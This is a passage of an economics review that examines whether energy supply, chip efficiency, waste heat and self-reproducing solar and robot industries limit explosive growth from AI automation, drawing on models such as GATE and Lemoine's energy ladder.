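At these rates, the number of AI workers could grow explosively on a constant supply of electricity, but the rest of the economy couldn't. A billion digital workers would need 700 gigawatts with 2023 chips, but only about 50 gigawatts after ten years of 30% annual efficiency gains, if physical limits on computing didn't intervene. Baking, smelting and transport would still need almost as much energy as before. If computing accounts for 2% of an economy's energy use, a 30% improvement in chip efficiency reduces the total by less than half a percent.

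### From 2% growth to 30% growth

The trends in the table are gains per calendar year, but it isn't clear whether efficiency gains depend on time or on economic growth. In Casey's data, American output grew by about 2.8% a year while efficiency rose by 2.0%, so each 1% of growth came with about 0.7% more efficiency. If the gains depend on time, an economy growing by 30% a year would still improve its efficiency by 2% a year, and its energy supply would have to grow by 27%. If they depend on growth, efficiency would improve by about 21% a year, and energy supply would have to grow by only 7% or 8%.

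There are good reasons to expect energy efficiency to improve faster during explosive growth than past yearly rates suggest. Fast growth renews equipment quickly, as noted earlier, and AI could add to the research on saving energy. The pace of improvement has also varied. Efficiency hardly improved in the United States when energy was cheap, and a shortage during explosive growth could raise prices far more than the oil shocks did.

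But adopting the best existing designs is a one-time gain. If they use half as much energy as the average machine, switching to them provides less than three years of 30% growth. After that, the economy depends on new designs, which engineers have to build and test before firms can adopt them widely. The trade-off estimated by Hassler and colleagues implies that if every researcher worked on saving energy, efficiency would improve by about 18% a year and all other progress would stop. That scenario is far outside their data, so the true maximum could be much lower. To reach 21%, AI would have to increase the total amount of research or make it more productive.

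Energy efficiency could even get worse for a while. Contucci and colleagues report that output per unit of energy in England and Wales nearly halved when coal and steam arrived, and had recovered only slightly by 1900. They attribute this to people adopting steam engines before anyone understood the science, and warn that the same could happen with AI. One country's experience is weak evidence for that theory, and there is a simpler explanation. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, as summarised by Stern and Kander, British coal was cheap and British workers were expensive, so replacing workers with machines was profitable even if the machines wasted a lot of coal. Robots and AI workers could be profitable for the same reason wherever wages are high and energy is still cheap.

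## Fixed physical ceilings on energy and heat

Another way to account for energy is to leave it out of the production function and cap total use. The economy then grows as though energy were free until its energy use approaches a physical limit, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth or the heat the planet can get rid of.

### The cap on computing in GATE

*GATE* has a cap of this kind on computing power. If Q is the number of operations that all installed chips could perform in a year, the number available for AI is

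g(Q) = Q / (Q/C_L + 1), with C_L = 2.0 × 10^38 operations a year

When Q is far below C_L, the denominator is very close to 1 and nearly all the computing power is usable. When Q equals C_L, half of it is usable, and adding more chips can never raise the usable amount above C_L. The justification for this limit is that all the electricity chips consume ends up as heat in the environment.

The cap has little effect until the economy is close to it. If the stock of chips grows by 30% a year, usable computing grows by 29.7% when Q is a hundredth of C_L, by about 15% when Q equals C_L, and by less than 3% when Q is ten times C_L.

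C_L is an amount of energy multiplied by the efficiency of chips. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun, and the Earth intercepts a disc of it with an area of 1.27 × 10^14 square metres. That comes to 1.73 × 10^17 watts, or 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year. GATE lets computing use 1% of this, and

5.5 × 10^22 joules × 4 × 10^15 operations per joule = 2.2 × 10^38 operations

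which matches the model's figure after rounding. One percent sounds modest, but it is about 90 times the world's whole energy supply, which passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025 according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

The efficiency comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present chips. A chip must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat to erase one bit of information at room temperature, and storing bits reliably takes perhaps ten to a hundred times more. Ho and colleagues multiply this by the number of transistors that must switch in each operation, roughly 30 to 3,000, and add the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, and the true limit could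 easily be five times higher or lower. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, a very different design that would recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

This estimate is for operations on 4-bit numbers. GATE uses the H100's speed for 16-bit operations, which take about 16 times as much energy, so a like-for-like cap would be about 16 times lower. The next table recalculates the cap for different chips, still with 1% of sunlight. Its last column divides the cap by 10^15 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of what one digital worker needs.

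| Chip | Operations per joule | Cap (operations a year) | Digital workers at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit, 4-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^38 | 7,000 trillion |
| Theoretical limit, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^37 | 430 trillion |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 3.9 trillion |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 7.7 × 10^34 | 2.4 trillion |

With the B200, the cap is about 1,800 times lower than the default, and with the H100 about 2,900 times lower. Even the lowest cap allows around 300 digital workers per person. GATE starts with about 10^28 operations a year for running AI, so this computing power could double every year for 34 years before reaching the default cap, and for 23 years before reaching the H100 cap.

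Chips are also approaching the theoretical limit on their efficiency fairly quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can improve about 207-fold over the H100 for 16-bit operations. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 16 years. After that, unless a new kind of chip arrives, 30% more computing would take 30% more electricity. Efficiency gains already lag behind the growth in computing. As of 2025, training the most advanced models took twice as much power as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

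### What the cap leaves out

C_L doesn't depend on how many power stations exist. Suppose an economy doubles its chip capacity from 10^30 to 2 × 10^30 operations a year and builds no new power stations. By the formula, all but about one in a hundred million of those operations are usable. In reality, half the chips would stand idle if the grid had no spare power.

GATE comes closest to representing an electricity shortage through the extra cost of expanding quickly. With the default settings, adding chips worth 30% of the existing stock within a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. But these extra costs are based on the time it takes to build a chip factory, about two years. The paper lists electricity supply as a bottleneck that the extra costs may not fully capture and leaves it to later versions.

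Energy also limits how much computing a dollar can buy, because electricity costs money however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that does the work of one digital worker uses about $600 of electricity a year, and a chip at the theoretical limit would use about $3. GATE assumes that the price can fall to 1 cent when it sets the maximum computing a dollar can ever buy. At 10 cents, that maximum would be a tenth as high, though still thousands of times the starting level.

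The default model doesn't need any other planetary limits because it holds technology outside computing constant. If AI could also speed up research in general, growth would often be hyperbolic, and consumption would have no upper bound. The model's planner could no longer add up people's well-being over all future years, so the GATE paper says this version would probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

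That is a statement about how to solve the model, not evidence that the limits are near. Almost any finite ceiling would make the calculation possible, and in hyperbolic growth its height has little effect on when growth stops. In the earlier example, where growth starts at 10% a year and output becomes infinite after 40 years, output has risen a hundredfold after 27 years, ten-thousandfold after 36 and a millionfold after 39. If the true ceiling were ten thousand times initial output and a modeller set it a hundred times too high, growth in the model would stop about three years late.

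### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use has room to grow by three orders of magnitude, since 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reach the Earth and consumption is 4 × 10^13 watts. They estimate two orders of magnitude for land, rounding up from a ratio of 67 between the 100 million square kilometres that are habitable and the 1.5 million that are built up. Given that much room, they judge that scarce inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth.

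Both of their energy figures are wrong, and both errors weaken their case. The Earth intercepts 1.73 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, about four times as much as they say. They may have multiplied the average sunlight over the whole globe, 340 watts per square metre, by the area of the Earth's disc, which gives almost exactly a quarter of the right answer. Consumption of 600 exajoules a year is 1.9 × 10^13 watts, about half their figure. With both corrections, the Earth intercepts about 9,000 times as much power as humanity consumes.

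| Room for growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67-fold (habitable land) | 142 | 44 | 16 |
| 100-fold | 156 | 48 | 18 |
| 1,000-fold | 234 | 72 | 26 |
| 9,000-fold (all sunlight) | 308 | 96 | 35 |

The table assumes that energy and land use grow in step with output. Correcting the two energy figures increases the margin more than eightfold, but this adds only about eight years at 30% growth.

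In practice the margin is smaller, because nobody can collect all the sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of it would have to cover at least 28 million square kilometres to supply a hundred times today's energy. That is almost 20 times the world's built-up area, though panels can also go in deserts and on the sea. A thousandfold increase would take more than half of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Clouds and the atmosphere block some sunlight, so the panels would need even more area. If the energy comes from the Sun, the margin for energy therefore depends on the margin for land. Nuclear power would need far less land, but its heat is a bigger problem.

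An economy that jumped to 30% annual growth soon after full automation could sustain it for one or two decades within these margins, so Erdil and Besiroglu are right that the ceilings alone don't rule out explosive growth. As evidence that an economy can grow that fast, they cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. They find it plausible that AI could help double that peak rate. But China was catching up with richer countries and could use machines that others had already designed. Its growth rates also describe the whole economy, so they don't show that energy supply could grow by 30% a year.

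### Time to a limit at a given growth rate

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, turn the same comparison into a formula. If energy demand starts at D and grows exponentially at rate r, it reaches a limit M when D e^(rt) = M. Solving for the time gives

t = k/r, with k = ln(M/D)

For sunlight, they take M as 5,474,000 exajoules a year and D as 633. The ratio is about 8,600 and its logarithm is 9.1. At 2% growth, demand would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 450 years, and at 15% after about 60. (The rate r is continuous, so growth of 30% a year corresponds to r = 0.26 and a time of 35 years.)

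Because k is a logarithm, even enormous resources buy little time. The whole output of the Sun is over two billion times what the Earth receives, yet k rises only to 30.6. An economy whose energy use grew by 30% a year would need all of it about 82 years after it had used up the Earth's share. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collectors in space the obvious next step if AI's demand keeps growing. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.)

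The growth rates are assumed rather than derived. The 15% rate is the recent annual growth of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The 60-year figure comes from applying this rate to all energy use from the start. If only AI's energy use grew by 15% a year, from its actual level of roughly 1.7 exajoules, it would reach the same limit in about 100 years. The simulation does separate AI's energy use from other demand, which grows by 2% a year. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100.

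The simulation includes the time it takes to build power stations, but an electricity shortage never changes the growth rates. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a lack of new training data, but none of them affects the rates in the simulation. The simulation also has no economic output that could pay for power stations or fall when electricity runs short. The formula therefore gives the date at which a chosen curve reaches a limit, but no reason to expect the economy to follow that curve.

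### Waste heat

Fusion could in principle supply far more energy than sunlight. Fusion reactors could use deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, as fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater holds more than 20 million times the energy of all coal, oil, gas and uranium. But almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, and the planet can only get rid of more heat by becoming warmer.

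They derive a limit from this, the point at which the Earth's surface reaches 100°C, and name it after Lord Kelvin's temperature scale. They get k ≈ 10, so at 15% growth the oceans would reach boiling point after 67 years. Their value of k implies a starting temperature of about −18°C, the average for the Earth's surface if there were no greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 15°C lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years.

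The choice of 100°C matters more, since life would be in trouble long before then. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, consider two lower thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42°C the planet could start to lose its water to space. They calculate the warming ΔT from the heat H that people release per square metre of the Earth's surface:

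ΔT = T × [(1 + 4H / ((1 − A) S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin. S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects, 30%. H is only about 0.04 watts per square metre today.

The next table shows the energy use that corresponds to each threshold under this formula, if all the extra energy comes from fuels such as uranium, deuterium or coal. It excludes warming from carbon dioxide.

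| Direct warming | Energy use (today = 1) | Years at r = 0.02 | Years at r = 0.15 | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 85 | 222 | 30 | 17 |
| 6°C | 520 | 313 | 42 | 24 |
| 42°C | 4,400 | 419 | 56 | 32 |
| 85°C (boiling point) | 11,000 | 465 | 62 | 35 |

The formula probably underestimates the warming. For the heat that climate scientists expect in the industrial regions of America and Europe by 2100, it gives 0.36°C of warming, while detailed simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula also leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming.

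Seen this way, GATE's ceiling of 1% of sunlight is sensible. Producing that much energy in nuclear reactors would release 3.4 watts of heat per square metre, enough for about 1°C of warming by the formula. The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

Solar power causes less warming than nuclear power because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that with perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, the extra heat is 30% of the energy collected. A more realistic panel that converts 20% of the light adds about 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity, while a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 3. Wind and water power add almost no heat directly. An economy running on solar power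 could therefore produce about twice as much electricity as a nuclear one for the same warming, but 30% annual growth would use up that advantage in less than three years.

Nachtrieb and Smith's argument that better technology can't get around the heat limit holds for energy use on Earth but not for output, because technology can also raise output per unit of energy. Such gains would delay the warming only briefly. If output grew by 30% a year and energy efficiency improved by 2% a year, direct warming would reach 6°C after 26 years, instead of 24 without the improvement.

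### The size of the economy and the speed of growth

A ceiling on energy limits the size of the economy to

(maximum energy use / present energy use) × (future output per unit of energy / present output per unit of energy)

times its present size. With 1% of the sunlight and no gain in efficiency, for example, the economy could become about 90 times as large as it is now. If efficiency also rose tenfold, the limit would be 900 times.

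In a model where the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, a ceiling on the economy's size also limits how fast it can grow. In the hyperbolic example, growth rises from 10% to 30% after an 81-fold expansion, just below a 90-fold ceiling. If growth starts at 5%, output has to rise about 1,300-fold to reach 30%, and if it starts at 3%, 10,000-fold. Without better energy efficiency, even all the sunlight reaching the Earth would not be quite enough for the 10,000-fold expansion. This limit doesn't apply to the digital-worker model, where growth can be 30% a year from the start.

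But how soon the economy reaches a ceiling also depends on how fast people or machines can build energy supply. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 1% of the sunlight in about 17 years; at 3%, it would take about 150. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and at that rate reaching 1% would take almost 270 years.

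## Energy supply that the economy builds for itself

How fast an economy can expand its energy supply depends on whether building power stations and solar panels requires people. If it does, the size of the population limits how much the economy can build. If machines and energy are enough, each new panel helps to build more panels, and supply can grow exponentially as long as there is room for it.

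Lemoine's *Climbing the Energy Ladder* models both situations. Of published work, it comes closest to a growth model with both automation and endogenous energy supply.

### Four kinds of energy

Lemoine uses a Cobb-Douglas function for output. With the exponents from the simulations, it is

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.25 E^0.05

L, K and E are the labour, capital and energy used to make goods and services, and the rest of each goes into producing energy. L is entirely human labour. The economy saves a fixed share of its output, and a planner divides the inputs between the two uses to make people as well off as possible over time.

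The kinds of energy differ in what people have to do to get more of it.

| Kind | Example | What more energy requires | Output per person in the long run, without technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | Wood, fodder | More work on a fixed area of land | Shrinks if the population grows |
| Mined | Coal | New mines, and continual work in them | Constant |
| Tapped | Oil, gas | New wells, which then flow by themselves | Constant or shrinking |
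| Manufactured | Solar panels | New panels | Constant, shrinking or growing |

With harvested energy, more workers and tools raise the harvest, but with diminishing returns. If the population grows at rate n, and land and capital have exponents h and k in harvesting, output per person grows at

(g_A − 0.05 h n) / (0.75 − 0.05 k)

where g_A is the rate of technical progress. With h = 0.5 and population growth of 1% a year, progress of only 0.025% a year is enough to keep output per person from shrinking. If energy had an exponent of 0.5, which may be more realistic for a society that lives on wood and fodder, it would take 0.25%.

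Opening a coal mine takes labour, capital and energy, and running it takes more labour and capital. The economy can always send more miners and machines into its existing mines, so energy supply can keep pace with the population however poor the mines are. Any technical progress then makes people richer. But coal can't raise output per person by itself, because both mining and the rest of the economy still need people.

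An oil well needs inputs only when a company drills it. After that, pressure in the ground sets the flow, and extra workers can't increase it. If drilling needs a lot of energy and the wells yield little, too little energy is left to replace the wells. Supply falls, which leaves even less energy for drilling. Output per person falls by 0.03% a year in Lemoine's simulation of this case, and by about 0.3% a year in another simulation, where energy easily replaces other inputs and the economy drills wells faster than it finds deposits.

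The ladder in the title comes from the May 2025 version of the paper, in which Lemoine assumes that oil and solar power have large upfront costs, such as learning to turn light into electricity. A society that lives on wood may be too poor to pay them. Coal was visible at the surface and easy to start using. The extra output from coal could pay the upfront costs of oil, and the output from oil could later pay those of solar power. The December 2025 version replaces this argument with an unfinished analysis of climate policy.

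### Solar panels that people make

With solar power, the economy has P panels, each of which delivers an amount of energy Q a year:

E = Q P

(yearly change in P) = (new panels) − δP

Here δ is the fraction of panels that wears out each year. The number of new panels is a CES function of energy and a bundle of labour and capital, with elasticity of substitution σ.

A panel's energy payback time is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. If σ is below one, extra workers and machines can shorten the payback time, but only down to a minimum, T. To keep the number of panels per person constant, the economy must spend at least a fraction (n + δ) T of its energy on new panels. Lemoine assumes that the population grows by 1% a year (n) and that panels lose 0.5% of their capacity a year (δ), so if T were 67 years, making panels would take all of the economy's energy. If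 T is any longer, energy per person has to shrink, and output per person shrinks with it. Lemoine calls this "energy-scarce degrowth".

A planner who discounts the future by 1.5% a year would stop maintaining the supply somewhat earlier, once T passed 50 years. Lemoine's formula puts the threshold at 90 years when σ is 0.5, which can't be right, because supply per person would already be shrinking at 67. The derivation requires that panel-making use no more energy than the economy has, but not that some amount of labour and capital could make enough panels with that energy.

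In theory, complementary inputs can make a solar economy shrink, but the correction matters little in practice because today's panels generate the energy used to make them within a few years at most. Even if 4% of panels wore out every year, this energy payback time would have to reach 20 years before energy per person had to shrink.

If σ is above one, the function allows the economy to make panels with energy alone. Now let T be the payback time of a panel made that way, which is longer than it would be with workers and machines helping. Energy per person can then grow at a steady rate of

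1/T − r − δ

where r is the discount rate. Energy makes panels and panels make energy, so neither runs into the limited number of people.

Lemoine simulates this case and finds that output per person grows by 0.2% to 0.3% a year. That sounds negligible, but it comes from a very poor panel. The chosen parameters imply a payback time of about 18 years, so energy per person grows by 3.4% a year. Making goods still takes people, and output per person grows at only

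0.05 / (0.05 + 0.7) = 1/15

of the rate at which energy per person grows.

With a payback time of one year, energy supply would grow 2.7-fold every year, while output per person would grow by about 7%. The planner would put 99.5% of all energy into making panels. With a Cobb-Douglas function, this would reduce the output of the rest of the economy by only 23%, but the loss would be ruinous if energy were a strong complement to other inputs.

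It's also hard to imagine making a panel from energy and almost nothing else. Lemoine cites only one estimate of the elasticity σ for the energy sector, a figure of 0.42 for mining, and describes it as noisy. This makes the version with robots more interesting, because it doesn't need σ to be above one.

### Robots that make panels and robots

In this version, robots replace people and ordinary capital in panel-making, and robots and energy also make more robots:

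(new panels a year) = a B₁^u E₁^(1−u)

(new robots a year) = b B₂^v E₂^(1−v)

B₁ and E₁ are the robots and energy that make panels, and B₂ and E₂ are those that make robots. The remaining energy goes into goods and services. A fraction δ of panels and a fraction ψ of robots wear out every year. Lemoine shows that energy per person can grow forever, with no technical progress, if and only if

a Q > (r + δ)/(1 − u) × [ (1 − u)v / (u(1 − v)) × ((r + ψ)/(v b))^(1/(1−v)) ]^u

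The condition is much simpler if all the exponents are one half:

a b Q > 4 (r + δ)(r + ψ)

The left side is the productivity of the whole loop, from panel-making (a) and robot-making (b) to the energy each panel delivers (Q), and the right side is wear and impatience. Because the three productivities multiply, good robots can make up for mediocre panels.

The growth rate g of energy per person follows from the same conditions:

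(g + r + δ)(g + r + ψ) = a b Q / 4

Suppose the discount rate is 1.5%, and 4% of panels and 10% of robots wear out each year. For energy to grow by 30% a year, the loop must be about 19 times as productive as the minimum needed for any growth. If robots then became twice as good at making both panels and robots, growth would rise to about 83% a year.

Growth is steady at any given productivity, because returns to scale are constant. Nothing in the model makes it accelerate.

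The model also does not predict explosive growth of output. Its robots make only panels and other robots, while people still make the goods, so output per person again grows at a fifteenth of the rate of energy per person. If energy per person grew by 30% a year, output per person would grow by less than 2%. Energy per person would have to increase about 50-fold every year for output per person to grow by 30%.

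This limit disappears if robots can also make the goods. Replacing L with robots gives

Y = A B^0.7 K^0.25 E^0.05

Robots and energy grow at rate g and capital grows in step with output, so output also grows at g. This economy could grow explosively without new ideas if its loop were productive enough. If robots also did research, the first section's condition for hyperbolic growth would apply with β = 1, and growth would accelerate.

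Lemoine deliberately leaves out research, but notes that cheap energy could speed it up and that energy research could draw scientists away from other fields. The model also has no measure of AI capability, and its robots can do the work from the start. It omits minerals, and it omits land because Lemoine expects sunny sites to remain plentiful for a long time. New panels start working as soon as the robots have made them.

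### The self-reproduction condition

Other economists had already worked out when robots can reproduce without people, though not with energy as an input. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) model an economy where robots can do every task, including making robots. Making them also takes ordinary machines, which the economy can accumulate. Their condition for robots to reproduce without people is that, if ordinary machines were free, making one unit of robot services would take less than one unit of robot services.

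In the main example, robot-making combines machines and work with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and a robot does a fraction ν of a person's work. Even with unlimited machines, output is at most twice the amount of work. If ν is 0.4, ten robots do the work of four people and can produce at most eight robots' worth of services, so without human help their number falls to zero. If ν is 0.6, ten robots can produce up to twelve robots' worth, and their number can grow.

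For a CES function with weight α on machines, the general condition is

ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1−σ))

when σ is below one. When σ is one or more, the condition always holds, because enough machines can make up for any lack of work.

Growth also requires some households to be patient enough to keep investing. If both conditions hold, Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person grows without bound, even without technical progress. If people also divide their extra income among goods in roughly constant proportions, labour's share of income falls to zero. Wages can still rise forever if people remain very productive compared with robots in some jobs.

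The threshold in Lemoine's robot economy has the same role as the patience condition. The model's production functions are Cobb-Douglas, so robots and panels can always reproduce, and the threshold marks the point at which they do so fast enough to outweigh depreciation and impatience.

Self-reproduction is harder when the robots must also supply their own energy. Suppose ten robots can make twelve, as above, but it takes three more to supply energy to them and their factory. Thirteen robots then make only twelve, so the population shrinks.

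Low substitutability limits growth much less when the economy can produce every input. Even if each panel takes a fixed amount of energy and robot work to build, the economy can grow exponentially as long as each round of production yields more of both than it uses. The elasticity of substitution was decisive in the earlier CES model because energy supply was set outside the model.

### Energy return and payback time

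The energy return on investment (EROI) usually covers an installation's whole life, so a solar panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it has an EROI of 25. Some energy analysts fear a "net energy cliff", where producing energy takes so much energy that too little is left for everything else. In the estimates Lemoine collects, the lowest EROI that could sustain a society ranges from 1.1 to 15.

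Lemoine defines EROI differently, for the whole economy at a single moment:

EROI = 1 + (growth in yearly energy supply) / (energy spent on building supply)

This ratio depends on both growth and panel quality. It equals 1 in an economy with a constant energy supply, even if the panels are excellent. The robot economy can sustain growth only if the ratio exceeds 1 by a margin that depends on population growth, wear and impatience. With the parameters from the simulations, that margin is less than 0.03.

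EROI alone doesn't determine whether the economy grows. In the simulation where energy becomes abundant, EROI falls to about 1.05, and Lemoine warns against using its distance from the cliff to judge whether energy is fuelling growth. Lemoine calibrates the model by setting its EROI to 7.75, an average from the literature on solar panels. In that literature, EROI normally means the lifetime ratio, which isn't interchangeable with the ratio in the model.

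Payback time is a better guide to speed. Suppose 100 panels deliver 100 units of energy a year and each new panel takes one unit to make, so that the payback time is one year. If the economy reinvests 30% of the energy, it makes 30 new panels. Four old ones wear out, so after a year there are 126. In general,

growth = (share of energy reinvested) / (payback time in years) − (share of panels that wear out)

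The next table applies this formula to current estimates, again assuming that 30% is reinvested and 4% wears out. The first two payback times come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026). The other two are converted from lifetime EROIs that Lemoine cites, assuming a 25-year life.

| Basis of the estimate | Payback time | Growth of the panel stock | Share of energy needed for 30% growth |
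|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels at large solar farms | 1 year | 26% | 34% |
| An American power sector built from solar farms | 1.57 years | 15% | 53% |
| Solar panels with an EROI of 7.75 | 3.2 years | 5% | More than all of it |
| A complete renewable energy system with an EROI of 5 | 5 years | 2% | More than all of it |

At an EROI of 7.75, an economy could maintain its energy supply with about 13% of its energy, but it couldn't sustain 30% growth because the invested energy comes back too slowly. Whether solar power can support explosive growth therefore depends on which EROI estimate is right. The estimates differ partly because some include storage and other equipment.

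Estimates of a solar panel's energy payback time also differ in how they count electricity. Many studies count a panel's output as the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which can be about three times as much energy. This shortens the calculated payback time if the factories that make the panels use heat, because the heat isn't scaled up in the same way. For an economy that ran entirely on solar electricity, the calculation would have to use the electricity itself.

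The assumed wear matters less than it seems to. Few panels are old in a stock that grows by a quarter every year, so if each panel lasted exactly 25 years, growth in the first row would be close to 30%.

### Why payback time alone is too optimistic

Payback time covers the energy that goes into a panel, but the economy must also build factories to make panels, and a growing economy needs ever more of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* measures this with a breakeven time, which is the energy it took to build a factory divided by the energy that passes through it each year. For the American semiconductor industry, the breakeven time is 235 days, or 0.64 years. If panel factories were similar, the formula would become

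(growth + wear) × (payback time) × (1 + 0.64 × growth) = (share of energy reinvested)

and the growth rate in the example would fall from 26% to 22%. In a slowly growing economy, the factories would hardly matter, because each one makes panels for decades. At high growth rates, most factories are new and have made few panels so far.

An extra year between spending the energy and getting the first power also slows growth, from 26% to 21%, because this year's panels have to be built with last year's smaller energy supply. With both the factories and the delay, growth is about 19%.

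Other industries also have to keep up with panel-making, which needs glass, silicon, machines and robots. The industries that supply these need energy and machines of their own. To find out how fast they can all grow together, we need a model of the whole economy.

### How fast a whole industrial economy could double

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) calculates this from official American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The calculation covers 398 industries and assumes that machines do all the work, with no other technical progress. It looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest if the economy reinvests everything, a rate named after the mathematician John von Neumann. On this path, every industry satisfies

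output = (materials used up) + (replacements for worn-out capital) + g × (capital in use)

In an economy with just one industry, producing $1 of output a year might require $1 of capital and use up 50 cents on materials and 10 cents on replacing worn-out capital. That would leave 40 cents for expansion, so the economy would grow 40% a year.

Robots and AI are a small part of the cost in this estimate. It assumes that a $30,000 robot body does $260,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in about six weeks. It also assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre, with eight AI chips, does the mental work of more than a hundred workers. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy could double in a little over two years.

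The growth rate depends more on how intensively factories run. If they ran as they would in a national emergency, the economy could grow by about 80% a year and double in 1.2 years. If they ran around the clock, it could double in nine months. These figures allow for higher mining costs and for average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In an illustration where people consume part of the output, the doubling times lengthen to about 2.2 years (growth of 38% a year) and 1.2 years.

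This model yields explosive growth at a steady rate, even though it has almost no flexibility because every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Growth is possible because the modeled economy can produce all of its inputs, including energy.

The weakest assumption is that official industry categories are detailed enough to reveal bottlenecks. A reader objected that nobody may be able to double the production of the most advanced chips every year, and the author agreed that a broad industry category could hide a bottleneck. The 2017 tables also predate the boom in AI data centres. To grow at the fastest rate, the American economy would first have to shift much of its output from services and consumer goods to mining, metals and machinery.

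*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* illustrates that shift with an autonomous sector that receives a fraction of GDP from the rest of the economy and reinvests all of its own output. If the sector receives 5% of GDP a year and grows by 80% a year on its own, it takes a little over five years to accumulate capital worth 1.7 times GDP, about as much as American industry uses today. This assumes that the outside economy can supply exactly the machines the new sector needs.

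Energy becomes the tightest constraint if solar farms replace fossil fuels. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which also excludes capital that exists only to serve human workers, the power sector's payback time then rises from about one month to 1.57 years. The payback time is about 29 days for machine tools and 10 days for computing.

| Energy supply in the model | Highest growth rate of the economy |
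|---|---|
| Free energy | About 350% a year |
| Present American mix | About 215% a year |
| Solar electricity only | About 60% a year |

The solar payback time alone would allow growth of about 90% a year, but including the capital of other industries lowers the maximum to 60%. This estimate leaves out construction delays and consumption, so the practical maximum for a solar economy with present technology is lower. If people consumed half of the output that could go into expansion, growth would be roughly 27% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

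### Doubling times of weeks

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought (2025), also concerns robot factories that build more robot factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* lists its estimate among the earlier ones that agree with a doubling time of about a year. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss how the economy could double much faster than that. They distinguish three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs self-replicating factories, and finally builds things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources might set.

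A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels set a lower limit on the doubling time of a self-reproducing factory, because the factory can't power its copy until its panels have collected enough energy to make new ones. With today's panels, this is a good objection to doubling times of weeks.

Energy payback time limits growth much less if solar panels can be far lighter. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a solar power system designed to last one year instead of the usual 25. Its panel is a thin plastic film that robots roll out across the ground and staple down. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

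The same design shows how much payback time exaggerates the speed. If payback were the only constraint, the system could double in about 7 days. Adding the energy to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and adding delays raises it to 16. The factories enter through a growth-dependent payback time,

(payback time) = 10.4 days + 154 days² × g

where g is growth per day. Supply can grow at most at the rate of one over the payback time, so g × (payback time) = 1. This gives g = 0.054 per day, and hence the 13 days.

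These numbers describe what physics might permit rather than anything engineers have built. The panel depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The author used an AI model to help design the system and to estimate how light its factories could be. For example, the estimate for trucks that deliver materials is 19 times lower than the current American figure. Robots, vehicles and chips also have longer supply chains than panels, and the author thinks they could limit growth more than energy does.

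Minerals could become scarce as well. Building 100 terawatts of this design, about five times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in a little over six years. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs might do without caesium, so the shortage may force a change of design rather than stop growth.

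### AI developers that buy power

Instead of modelling the whole economy, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when AI capability could become infinite at a finite date. Capability I improves with computing power, data and energy. Energy capacity E and capital K change according to

(yearly change in E) = g_E(I, K, u) − s_E(E, u)

(yearly change in K) = c K^ζ − δK − χ(I)

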